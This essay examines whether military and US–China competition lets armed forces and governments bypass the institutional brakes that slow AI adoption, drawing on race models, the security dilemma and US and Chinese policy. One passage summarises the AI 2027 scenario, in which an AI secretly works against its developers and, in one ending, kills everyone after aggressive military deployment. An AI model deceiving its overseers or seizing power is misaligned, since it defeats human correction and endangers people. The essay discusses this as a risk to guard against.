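# Military and great-power competition as pressures that bypass institutional brakes on AI

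## The argument and the view of AI it answers

The argument about military and great-power competition is a reply to the forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) will spread slowly because hospitals, courts, banks and ministries are slow to change how they work. Institutional brakes are the rules, liability, testing, professional caution and organisational habits that delay the use of a new technology in such places. The argument is that armed forces facing a rival will fund and use AI despite these brakes, and that governments afraid of falling behind another great power will loosen them for everyone else as well. In practice, these powers are the United States and China, each afraid of the other.

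Adoption is one user's or organisation's decision to use a technology, and diffusion is the technology's spread through a society or an armed force. Both differ from capability growth, which is improvement in what the best AI systems can do, regardless of who uses them. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, can improve every few months while most offices work as they did before.

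### The normal-technology view

The forecast that AI will spread slowly comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that its large economic and social effects will take decades. The word does not mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

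The essay *AI as Normal Technology* splits the path from laboratory to social effect into four stages. Invention means developing new AI methods, such as large language models (the systems behind chatbots). Innovation means making products with those methods. Adoption and diffusion follow. Narayanan's slides of the same title illustrate the stages with programming. Language models are the method, an AI code editor is the product, early adoption is individuals making simple apps with it, and the last stage is extremely personalised software.

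Each stage has its own speed limit. The pace of invention depends on hardware, money, and whether researchers look beyond popular ideas; the field sidelined neural networks for decades, for example. But Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because they think benefits and harms come mainly from deployment.

Innovation slows when the mistakes needed for learning have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed the best humans at chess after only a few hours of playing against itself, where losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving allows trials in more conditions, and the data from those trials improves the driving further. That loop took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round of trials could go beyond the last.

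How fast a technology diffuses depends on how quickly people and organisations adapt. Citing Paul David's work on electrification, Narayanan and Kapoor note that its gains still hardly showed in productivity statistics nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Owners got little out of electric power until they redesigned the whole factory around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. For AI, they cite an August 2024 study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but this use made up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

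Narayanan and Kapoor find that the limit on how fast AI spreads is tightest in high-stakes uses. For an earlier paper, they listed about 50 applications in which software predicts a person's future to inform a decision about them, such as predictions of criminal risk, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most of these use simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none uses the transformer, the design behind current language models. They attribute the lag largely to safety, because a complex model can fail in ways that its testers did not foresee. Their example is a sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic, which looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the test data in effect included the answer. Regulation makes this caution a legal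 requirement, as with the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices or the European Union's requirements for high-risk AI. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that slow diffusion will remain the norm wherever errors have serious consequences.

### The exclusion of military AI

Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that safety slows a weapon more than it slows a sepsis alarm, though one might expect it to. They discuss military AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's section on arms races, which they define as competitors deploying increasingly powerful AI with inadequate oversight and control. Their definition includes militaries, but a paragraph later they "explicitly exclude military AI" from the analysis, saying that it involves classified capabilities and "unique dynamics" that need a deeper treatment than the essay could give.

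Companies race to the bottom on safety when somebody else pays for the accidents, and regulation ends the race by making them pay. Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason for countries to race to the bottom as regulators, since a state that allows unsafe AI mostly hurts its own people. They compare AI to nuclear power, which never had an arms race because reactor accidents do their harm locally and the public in many countries turned against the technology. Nuclear weapons did have an arms race, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that weapons may be the right comparison for military AI, which they call an area of concern.

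In a great-power conflict, governments might in theory accept less safety at home so that their own AI industry wins globally. Narayanan and Kapoor write that there is "currently no indication that this is happening". Their claim dates from April 2025 and covers only the non-military adoption of AI, "as opposed to development". They observe that talk of a race between the United States and China was about building models, and they had seen no matching rush to adopt AI haphazardly. They urge people who work on AI safety to keep up the pressure on policymakers so that this does not change.

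An armed force that rushes AI into use is a problem for the essay's normal-technology view only if the rush spreads to civilian users or to the companies that build the models.

### The rebuttal

The fullest reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by forecasters at the AI Futures Project who expect AI to transform the world within years. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor most deeply about invention. They think AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will overcome most of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Their objection about diffusion does not depend on this prediction. They argue that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative users, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace.

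Their evidence is civilian. They write that good AI tools for predicting sepsis still do not exist, but that one study found 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another found that 79% of legal professionals used AI, up from 19% a year earlier. These figures count anyone who uses the tools, however little, so the point about working hours still applies. Individual use is also a way around institutional brakes that carries over badly to war. A doctor can consult a chatbot without telling the hospital, but an army that puts AI into a weapon or a headquarters mostly has to do it as an institution, with a budget and formal approval, which requires the institution itself to relax its rules.

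The AI Futures Project then names the three adopters that matter most in its forecast: the AI labs, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military. The labs matter most because they face few rules, they know their own products well, and AI that speeds up AI research would directly drive capability growth. Government officials matter because they write the regulations, and the group cites a survey in which 51% of government employees said they use AI at least several times a week. The group says little about the military and admits it doesn't know the details, but it points to the $800 million in contracts that the Pentagon signed with four AI companies in 2025.

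The group makes a more interesting argument in the reply's appendix. The best American AI comes from civilian companies such as OpenAI and Google rather than arms makers such as Lockheed Martin. A government that wants the best AI for its forces will therefore hesitate to restrain these companies, even where restraint would otherwise be wise. This holds even if the armed forces adopt AI slowly, because the expectation that they will need it is enough. The group's only support is its impression of opponents of regulation, who cite competition with China. It expects that, if questioned, they would admit they largely mean military competition.

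### The arms race in *AI 2027*

The same group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research to win "twin arms races" against its American competitors and against China, whose leading company in the scenario is DeepCent.

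In the story, the Pentagon starts small in late 2026, hiring OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research, and bureaucracy and the procurement process slow integration. In February 2027 China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model (the numbers that make up the trained system, which allow a thief to run a copy). By August the White House believes it must keep building more capable AI or lose catastrophically to China. It draws up contingency plans to seize the datacentres of trailing American companies and to bomb Chinese ones, and Chinese overtures about arms control produce no agreement.

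The decisive choice comes in the autumn, after OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system is working against them. The safety team wants to shelve the system until they understand it, but DeepCent is two months behind, and OpenBrain's leaders fear that a pause would hand China the lead. In one of the two endings, a joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to carry on. The government then deploys the AI aggressively throughout the military, which the AI Futures Project's summary attributes to the system's excellent test results and the race with China, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other ending, the United States pools its leading projects, outside researchers help build a system that people can monitor, and humanity survives, though a small committee holds the power.

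*AI 2027* is a scenario, not evidence, and it describes much of its content as guesswork. For most of the story, it presents rivalry as a pressure on one decision, whether to stop developing a dangerous system. Militaries deploy AI widely only once it far exceeds human ability, and the plot includes slow defence procurement. The scenario therefore depends much less on military enthusiasm for AI than on fear of a rival's lead, and proof that armies buy software slowly would do little to weaken it.

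### What both sides have written since

Sullivan (2026), a law professor at the US Military Academy, addresses the exclusion in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*. He argues that armed forces are integrating AI far faster than civilian institutions because the pressures that normally slow a technology are weaker in war, and sometimes reversed. He attributes this to rivalry, secrecy and harms that fall on others, and he doubts that rules designed for civilian AI will work for military AI.

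Narayanan and Kapoor do not seem to have filled the gap themselves. They had an obvious chance to do so in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article published in Asterisk in November 2025, in which they and members of the *AI 2027* team set out what they agree on. Both sides accept that AI will diffuse fairly gradually through the economy until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that such systems would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed them within the next decade. Accepting gradual diffusion is a sizeable concession from the short-timeline side, which had earlier stressed the most aggressive adopters. But the concession concerns the economy, and the article does not discuss adoption by armed forces. It mentions nuclear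 weapons only in a list of things that AI should not control. Narayanan and Kapoor may still treat the subject more fully in a book planned for 2027, which they announced in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter where they are extending their framework.

### The argument in four premises

The argument from military competition usually arrives in a single sentence about not losing to China. Spelled out, it has four premises.

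1. Rivalry raises the cost of delay. A state that expects its rival to field AI first comes to see waiting as a danger in itself.
2. Defence bodies can escape the brakes that hold civilian institutions, for example by waiving their own rules or working in secret.
3. They therefore adopt AI early, before civilian users with comparable risks do.
4. Their adoption, or their money, speeds up AI as a whole.

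The argument's inference is weaker than it looks, because an armed force that fears its rival and is free of civilian rules may still lack the money or trained staff to use AI, or a commander who trusts the software.

Strategy papers, official speeches and theories of conflict bear on what a state loses by delaying (premise 1). The most common theory is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe and respond in kind. These sources are good evidence of what leaders believe, or want others to believe, but poor evidence of what their forces do, because a ministry can announce a race and then continue at its usual pace.

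Checking whether defence bodies escape the brakes (premise 2) requires looking at their rules. The important ones govern test and evaluation, the formal checks of whether a military system works and is safe before troops receive it. Many of these rules are non-statutory, meaning that a department sets them by its own policy and can waive them without a change in the law. The treatment of AI companies that limit military use of their models is also relevant, because a supplier's terms can slow an armed force just as a regulation can.

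Evidence for early adoption (premise 3) has to come from actual use, and the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran provide a record of it. Much of that record concerns targeting software and terminal guidance. Targeting software gathers sensor and intelligence data to find, rank or propose targets for people to approve. Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a drone to its target over the last stretch of flight without a pilot's signal. Such software does not necessarily use a frontier model, so its spread at the front is only indirect evidence about general-purpose AI. Procurement records can be evidence against the premise, especially when they show a prototype-to-production gap, where many defence projects stall because a working prototype has no budget line for mass purchase.

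Premise 4, that any of this speeds up AI as a whole, is the hardest to establish, and battlefield reports provide little evidence about it. The relevant evidence is how military spending on AI compares with commercial spending, which techniques pass from military to civilian use, and which regulations governments drop or soften for the sake of their armed forces. If the military buys only what commercial labs would have built anyway, and the labs' regulators carry on as before, then the forecast for hospitals and courts still holds, however fast the armed forces adopt AI.

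## Why rivals accept risks that civilian institutions refuse

A hospital that waits a year for a safer diagnostic tool loses a year of its benefits, while an armed force that waits may also face an enemy that did not. The claim that rivalry makes delay more harmful rests on this extra danger. The theory of the security dilemma explains how the danger grows, and game theorists have modelled how much safety a competitor will give up because of it.

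### From uncertainty to early fielding

The security dilemma starts with a state's inability to see its rival's AI capabilities. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that AI is hard to monitor because its military and civilian uses are intertwined and often work in the same way, whereas nuclear technology needs visible facilities. To check on a rival's AI, a state would have to look into the rival's military and economic secrets. Its planners therefore have only a wide range of estimates.

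Military planners tend to prepare for the worst plausible estimate of a rival's capabilities. Sullivan connects this habit to a saying among commanders, "the enemy gets a vote", meaning that an operation succeeds only if they have judged the adversary correctly. Planners would rather waste money by overestimating a rival than risk losing a war by underestimating it. So the state gives a system to its troops earlier than it would like, as insurance.

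When a state fields an AI system, its rival can see the system but not the motive behind it. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* observes that what one side considers reasonable hedging looks like aggression to the other. The rival then raises its estimate of the threat and rushes its own system into service, which the first state takes as proof that it was right to worry. This can happen even if neither state wants a war or a lead.

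In the missile race of the 1950s, the United States thought the Soviet Union had far more missiles than it did. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, recount that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 of factories turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. In 1961, Washington learned that the Soviet Union had only four, while the United States had 40. The United States nevertheless had more than 1,000 by 1965, so the mistaken estimate explains why the build-up began better than why it continued.

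Experts disagree about whether a faster race is more dangerous. In the 2025 collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows who has which capabilities, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage replies that haste leads competitors to cut corners on safety. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on their beliefs about a rival's AI, which may be wrong. The security dilemma can therefore operate whether or not the United States and China are in an arms race.

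### A threshold for fielding early

A simple inequality makes the decision clearer. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real system. A state fields early if

pL > (1 − e)c

where

- p is the chance that the rival fields first;
- L is the loss to the state if the rival does;
- c is the cost of early failure, averaged over how likely the failure is;
- e is the share of that cost that falls on others.

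A state fields an AI system early if pL > (1 − e)c, where p is the probability that waiting leads to a loss of L, c is the harm if the system fails, and e is the share of that harm that falls on others. Suppose L is 30 and c is 10. A state that bears all the harm itself (e = 0) fields early only if p is above 10/30, or 33%. If 60% of the harm falls on others (e = 0.6), the state counts only 4 of the 10, and the threshold drops to 4/30, or 13%.

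Worst-case planning changes the value of p used in the inequality. Suppose analysts estimate that p is between 5% and 40%, with a best guess of 20%. A state that bears all the harm from its own failures waits if it uses the best guess, but fields the system if it uses the worst case. A state that can shift 60% of that harm onto others fields the system in either case.

One state's preparations can also prompt its rival to prepare. Suppose each state prepares if it puts the chance of the other fielding first above a threshold of 13%. State A puts that chance at 15%, so it starts to prepare. State B puts it at 10% and would have waited, but it notices A's preparations, raises its estimate to 50%, and prepares as well. If each state had borne all the harm from its own failures, the threshold would have been 33% and both would have waited.

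### A race to build the first AI

The inequality treats fielding as a yes-or-no choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models how much safety a competitor gives up to win. In the model, several teams, which could be companies or states, race to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

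A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team succeeds, the first team gets 1 minus its enmity, which runs from 0 to 1. A team with no enmity does not care who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The result is easiest to derive when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s times its enmity. But the team has also made disaster more likely by that same tiny amount, in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

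s = µ / (n × enmity)

or at total safety if this comes to more than 1. With more teams, each has less chance of winning, so its own recklessness hurts it less often and it takes fewer precautions. With more enmity, it has more to gain from overtaking a rival.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Setting µ at 2 in their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

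| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the danger in the model grows when teams know each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak and precautions if it is strong. Since the strongest team wins, the winner takes risks only if every team is weak. Once everyone's capability is public, even a very strong leader will take risks if the runner-up is close behind. At an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 sets its safety at 0.3 and so runs a 70% risk of disaster.

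These patterns have exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to have low capability.

In this model, teams neglect safety even though each would suffer the disaster in full, so rivalry alone is enough to produce recklessness. But the model assumes a single race with a prize for finishing first. That fits the fear of a rival's superintelligence in *AI 2027* better than it fits an army buying drone software, where a six-month delay is a disadvantage but rarely decisive.

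### What later models change

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to their model, with a parameter for how decisive a small lead is. When luck matters a lot, skipping precautions adds little to a state's chance of winning, so states keep them. Public knowledge of capabilities is then safer than private knowledge. It is more dangerous only when small leads are highly decisive and enmity is high.

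The atomic bomb fits the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues fairly well. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. As the estimates narrowed, the American and British governments became confident that a bomb was within reach, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project was taking 0.4% of US GDP. The size of a publicly known gap also matters. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that it was a close second, and it launched its own first satellite within four months. Argentina and Brazil, which knew they were far behind the nuclear powers, chose not to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate their model, so they are not an independent test of it.

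A state that is behind may still hold back a risky technology. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a laggard waits until it has caught up if it is weak or faces only a moderate adversary.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep adjusting how fast they advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. Both risk a profit-ending disaster whenever the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer stable and the leader waits for safety to catch up. At risk levels in between, either pattern can sustain itself, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China.

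Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, which seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, while the firms in the later model can respond to each other. A firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, and that threat helps keep both slow. A rival that can hide its progress until deployment can build a large lead before the other firm responds. The later model is closer to military AI in this respect, since armed forces classify their work and respond to each other for years.

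Models differ on whether the size of a disaster that would ruin both sides affects what each side chooses to do. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that each state may pause out of self-interest if uncontrolled superintelligence would be harmful enough compared with losing the race. In their model, which has not been peer reviewed, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In some of the situations it covers, both states would rather pause together but neither trusts the other to do so. By contrast, Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a disaster that hits everyone has no effect on the decision about when to deploy, however terrible it is.

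A small change to the threshold example shows why Tan's case differs from Roussel and colleagues' model. Suppose that whichever side fields first does damage c to both. The expected loss is then p(L + c) from waiting and c from fielding, so with the same numbers the threshold is 25%. If the rival is certain to field, p is 1 and waiting loses L + c, so the state fields however large c is. Tan assumes a race like this is already under way and that holding back protects nobody. In Roussel and colleagues' model, one state's pause can make it worthwhile for the other to pause, which lowers p, so the size of the disaster again affects the decision. A government that cannot check whether its rival has paused is closer to Tan's case.

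### Incentives, costs to others and secrecy

Sullivan does not use a formula, but each of his three reasons for fast military adoption corresponds to something in the example.

Incentives raise L and p. War rewards even small advantages in speed or precision, so being second does more harm than it usually does in business, and worst-case planning raises the estimate of p. Sullivan cites the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, which directs the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment (AI that does not quite do what its users intend). In the example's terms, this means assuming that pL is larger than (1 − e)c before anyone has looked at a particular system. The strategy also calls for a review of funding for exercises and experiments that make no meaningful use of AI, which gives units a reason to hurry regardless of what the enemy is doing.

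Losses that fall on outsiders raise e, but Sullivan's examples involve three different kinds of outsider. Taxpayers pay for failed projects, which spares the procurement office but not the state, so e is still close to zero for the state as a whole. Ukrainian soldiers and civilians bear the risk when foreign companies test weapons at the front. They are outsiders to the companies, but not to the Ukrainian government, which invites the companies. Civilians in Gaza are the clearest case, because they are not citizens of the state that chooses to use the software. Sullivan adds that under the law of war, expected civilian harm is weighed one strike at a time, so software that finds more lawful targets can increase the total harm even if every strike is lawful.

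The example assumes that the state knows p and c, which secrecy makes difficult. A rival's secrecy makes p uncertain and encourages the state to plan for the worst. The state's own secrecy can hide how often its systems fail, leading it to set c too low. Sullivan notes that in civilian life, judges notice when a chatbot has invented a citation, and job applicants sue over discriminatory hiring tools. Military failures are harder to see, even from the inside. He reports that military researchers attributed about half of the civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification and found that confirmation bias was a recurring problem. Classification and limits on government liability make it harder for victims to claim compensation, which also raises e.

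Neither Sullivan's account nor the example includes impatience. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that competing states push safety towards the lowest level they can live with because defeat by a rival feels immediate, while an AI system's failure lies in the future. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this discounting of the future as a source of pressure separate from the contest for the prize and the harm a racer does to others. A government that expects to leave office before the failures appear would have a lower threshold than the one in the example.

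### Does carelessness punish the state?

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a careless state, unlike a careless company, suffers the consequences of its own accidents. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists American steamboats, mines and meatpacking among the industries in which companies competed by cutting safety. They cite self-driving cars as an industry in which carelessness was punished, since Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

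In the threshold example, Narayanan and Kapoor's reply sets e at zero. That raises the threshold from 13% to 33%, which is a restraint, but a sufficiently frightened state will still field early. Civilian regulation more likely survives because L, the loss from coming second, is small. If L were 5 instead of 30, p would have to exceed 200%, so no degree of fear would justify fielding early. A country whose hospitals adopt AI a few years after its rival's becomes somewhat less efficient, but it does not lose a war. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about civilian AI may well be right, though the small loss from coming second supports it at least as much as the local nature of accidents does.

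Their contrast between nuclear power and nuclear weapons supports the same point. Local accidents and public backlash may have held reactors back, but a country also had little to fear from a rival that built them first. Letting a rival build the bomb first looked catastrophic. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but according to Emery-Xu and colleagues they stayed worried until after the first test in 1945. The United States went ahead even though it would have suffered that disaster too, partly because it had feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

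A public backlash also depends on people knowing what happened. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme from closed cities that most maps did not show. A leak from one of the programme's laboratories caused an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, which Emery-Xu and colleagues say killed more than 100 people. The accident was as local as any reactor accident, but secrecy shielded the programme from the public anger that held back nuclear power. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise a similar problem in social media, where harm is hard to trace to a product and companies have continued to compete in ways that harm the public. If Sullivan is right about secrecy, military AI is more like social media than self-driving cars in this respect.

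There is some experimental evidence on whether personal risk restrains a racer. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which players who ignore safety move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their own gains and harms nobody else. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a race of this kind. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

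Players often chose unsafe development, and did so about as often when the risk could reach 90% as when it could reach only 60%. Their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. In unplanned later analyses of 338 participants, the most reliable predictor was the opponent's last move. People chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had just done so. The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker, because race position was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. The players were individuals in a short game, whereas governments have advisers and months to decide. Still, the results count against the idea that a competitor will be careful simply because its own accidents would harm it.

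### Weapons that endanger their own side

The reply about local accidents also applies to militaries. An unreliable weapon can kill the troops who use it, or fail when they depend on it, so commanders have their own reasons to demand reliability, even when strategy papers emphasize speed.

This version is stronger than the civilian one because it affects both sides of the inequality. If failures kill a state's own soldiers, e falls. A weapon that does not work also fails to prevent the loss that justified hurrying. If r is the chance that the system works when needed, the state fields early only if prL > (1 − e)c. With L at 30, c at 10 and e at 0.6, a 40% chance that the system works raises the threshold for p from 13% to 33%, which cancels the effect of passing harm to others. If the state also bears all the harm from failures itself, the threshold is 83%.

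Biological weapons are the best historical example. They are relatively likely to infect whoever uses them, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that some writers see this risk as a reason states have rarely used them, even though the treaty against them is weak. The Soviet Union still developed them. Danger to one's own side seems to have discouraged use more than development, perhaps because a stored weapon can still serve as insurance against a rival.

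Militaries have their own reason to avoid unreliable weapons, but it applies unevenly to AI. It is strongest for an autonomous weapon that operates among friendly troops, who would be the first to suffer from a malfunction. It is much weaker for targeting software used far from the front, because a wrong recommendation mostly harms people near the target, and an army may count the software as working if enough of its other recommendations are right. Unreliability also can't deter a state that doesn't know how reliable a system is. Test and evaluation is the main way to find out before the system reaches the troops, so a force that skips it to save time is also guessing at whether the time saved is worth the risk.

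## How US–China rivalry enters AI policy

In July 2025 the White House published its AI strategy under the title *Winning the Race*. In an opening statement, President Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative, because America's competitors are racing to exploit the same technologies. His AI adviser David Sacks said that the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power, according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). Slogans like these are easy to issue, so the strategy's instructions to agencies are better evidence of how much rivalry matters.

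### The American case for speed

The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's diagnosis. According to the plan, the main obstacle is slow adoption, particularly in large, established organisations, and not necessarily the models or applications. Health care is its example of a slow sector. It attributes the delay to familiar causes, including distrust, complex regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. But the plan treats the delay as a problem to fix, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor see it as normal and partly healthy. The plan calls for a "try-first" culture and for sandboxes in which companies can deploy AI quickly with the help of regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration.

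The plan calls for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to regularly compare how far American, competing and hostile national security bodies have adopted AI, and to adapt their own programmes to the results. This makes the security dilemma part of routine planning, since a higher estimate of Chinese use becomes a reason for more American use. The agencies could in principle adapt by slowing down, but under the plan the United States must "aggressively adopt" AI in its armed forces to keep its military lead.

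The plan calls for secure and reliable military AI, and it recommends a research programme on interpretability, the study of why a model produces a given output. It recommends this research because nobody can reliably predict how the best models will behave, which makes them hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake. Safety research in this form is a way to use AI more widely, and perhaps sooner.

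By 2026, officials were applying the argument to building AI as well as using it. In a June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, the president told the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. In November, as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*, Trump told journalists that the United States was first in AI and China second, and that "whoever wins SI wins". (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.) Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and argued that the best defence was for American labs to stay at the frontier. His argument supports faster capability growth, which a purely military need for software would not require.

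Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a research scientist at the Army Cyber Institute, argues more carefully in an article for the Modern War Institute that the advantage in AI goes to whoever puts an invention into service first, because nobody can keep one to themselves for long. AI techniques spread through open publication, and models that anyone can download trail the best ones by about three months. Dotterrer concludes that during every week a model spends in testing or integration, the same capability is reaching adversaries, who may field it faster.

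Dotterrer's premise that any technical lead disappears within months also supports the opposite conclusion, because a state then loses less by letting its rival lead for a while. He avoids this by arguing that the lasting advantage lies in the organisation, whose trained staff and working routines are harder to copy than an algorithm. But an army takes years to build those, and skipping a few weeks of tests does little to speed that up.

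### What is known about China's side

China's government describes the United States in similar terms. In its 2019 defence white paper, it accused Washington of pursuing absolute military superiority and said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. Chinese military writers call this "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI does much of the sensing, planning and deciding that officers now do using computer networks.

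In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, cites Chinese scholars who imagine a battlefield "singularity", when combat becomes too fast for human decisions. One of them, Chen Hanghui, was affiliated with the Nanjing Army Command College. Scharre notes that American writers have had the same idea and call it "hyperwar". Chinese articles like these show what some officers are thinking about, but they are not evidence of what the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has bought or put into service.

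The claim that China adopts military AI faster than the United States rests largely on how China's institutions work. Dotterrer cites Shannon Vaughn of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, who sees China's progress as a contest over adoption more than technology. Under military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of joining civilian industry to the armed forces, the PLA can buy a commercial technique, then spread it through follow-on contracts and experiments with doctrine. Dotterrer adds that Chinese AI is not better than American AI by most measures, and he sees China's advantage as putting inventions to use faster.

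This is an inference from how the system is meant to work, and on paper American procurement also has a path from prototype to mass purchase. PLA purchase notices are stronger evidence than policy because they record orders and suppliers, but a contract does not show that the equipment works or that units trust it.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience of the Chinese market, partly supports this picture. He writes that Chinese agencies face far fewer delays from test and evaluation, though he gives no figure for how long their checks take. But he rejects the idea of a single state-directed effort. Chinese labs compete with one another to survive, and neither government had much idea what the Chinese company DeepSeek had achieved before it rose to prominence in January 2025. Graylin accepts that the state can still direct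 these companies when it sees a critical national interest.

Beijing has also slowed its own labs. After Washington allowed the American chipmaker Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying any. In November 2026, Bessent was still describing a "paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's effort to develop its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Beijing therefore does not put the speed of AI development above everything else, or it would have let its labs buy as many H200s as they could.

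Chinese scholars see the United States as setting the pace. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), an analysis of NSPM-11, predicts that one country's faster military use of AI will probably make others adjust, "generating competitive pressure to catch up". If the analysis is right, some of the Chinese adoption that American agencies measure will be a response to American adoption.

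The Fudan analysis also argues that more information and faster processing do not necessarily lead to sounder judgement in a crisis. If commanders trust a model too much, or do not check it against other systems, they may mistake a local clash for a strategic signal. Armed forces can see little of how rivals use AI or how closely people supervise it, and they lack a stable channel for reporting incidents. These doubts are about American policy, so they are weak evidence that the PLA will hold back, but they do suggest that experts in both countries worry about the same kinds of accident.

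### The case against calling it an arms race

Scharre thinks the term "arms race" is wrong for AI. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which two or more nations are in an arms race when their military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of military rivalry rather than domestic pressures. The nations must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked defence policies. Military spending normally grows by 4–5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10% and can reach 20–25%.

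The United States and China arguably meet the conditions on capabilities and linked policies, but Scharre finds that military AI does not meet the one on spending. He cites an estimate that the Pentagon's AI research and development came to $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion. In an October 2025 interview with podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1%.

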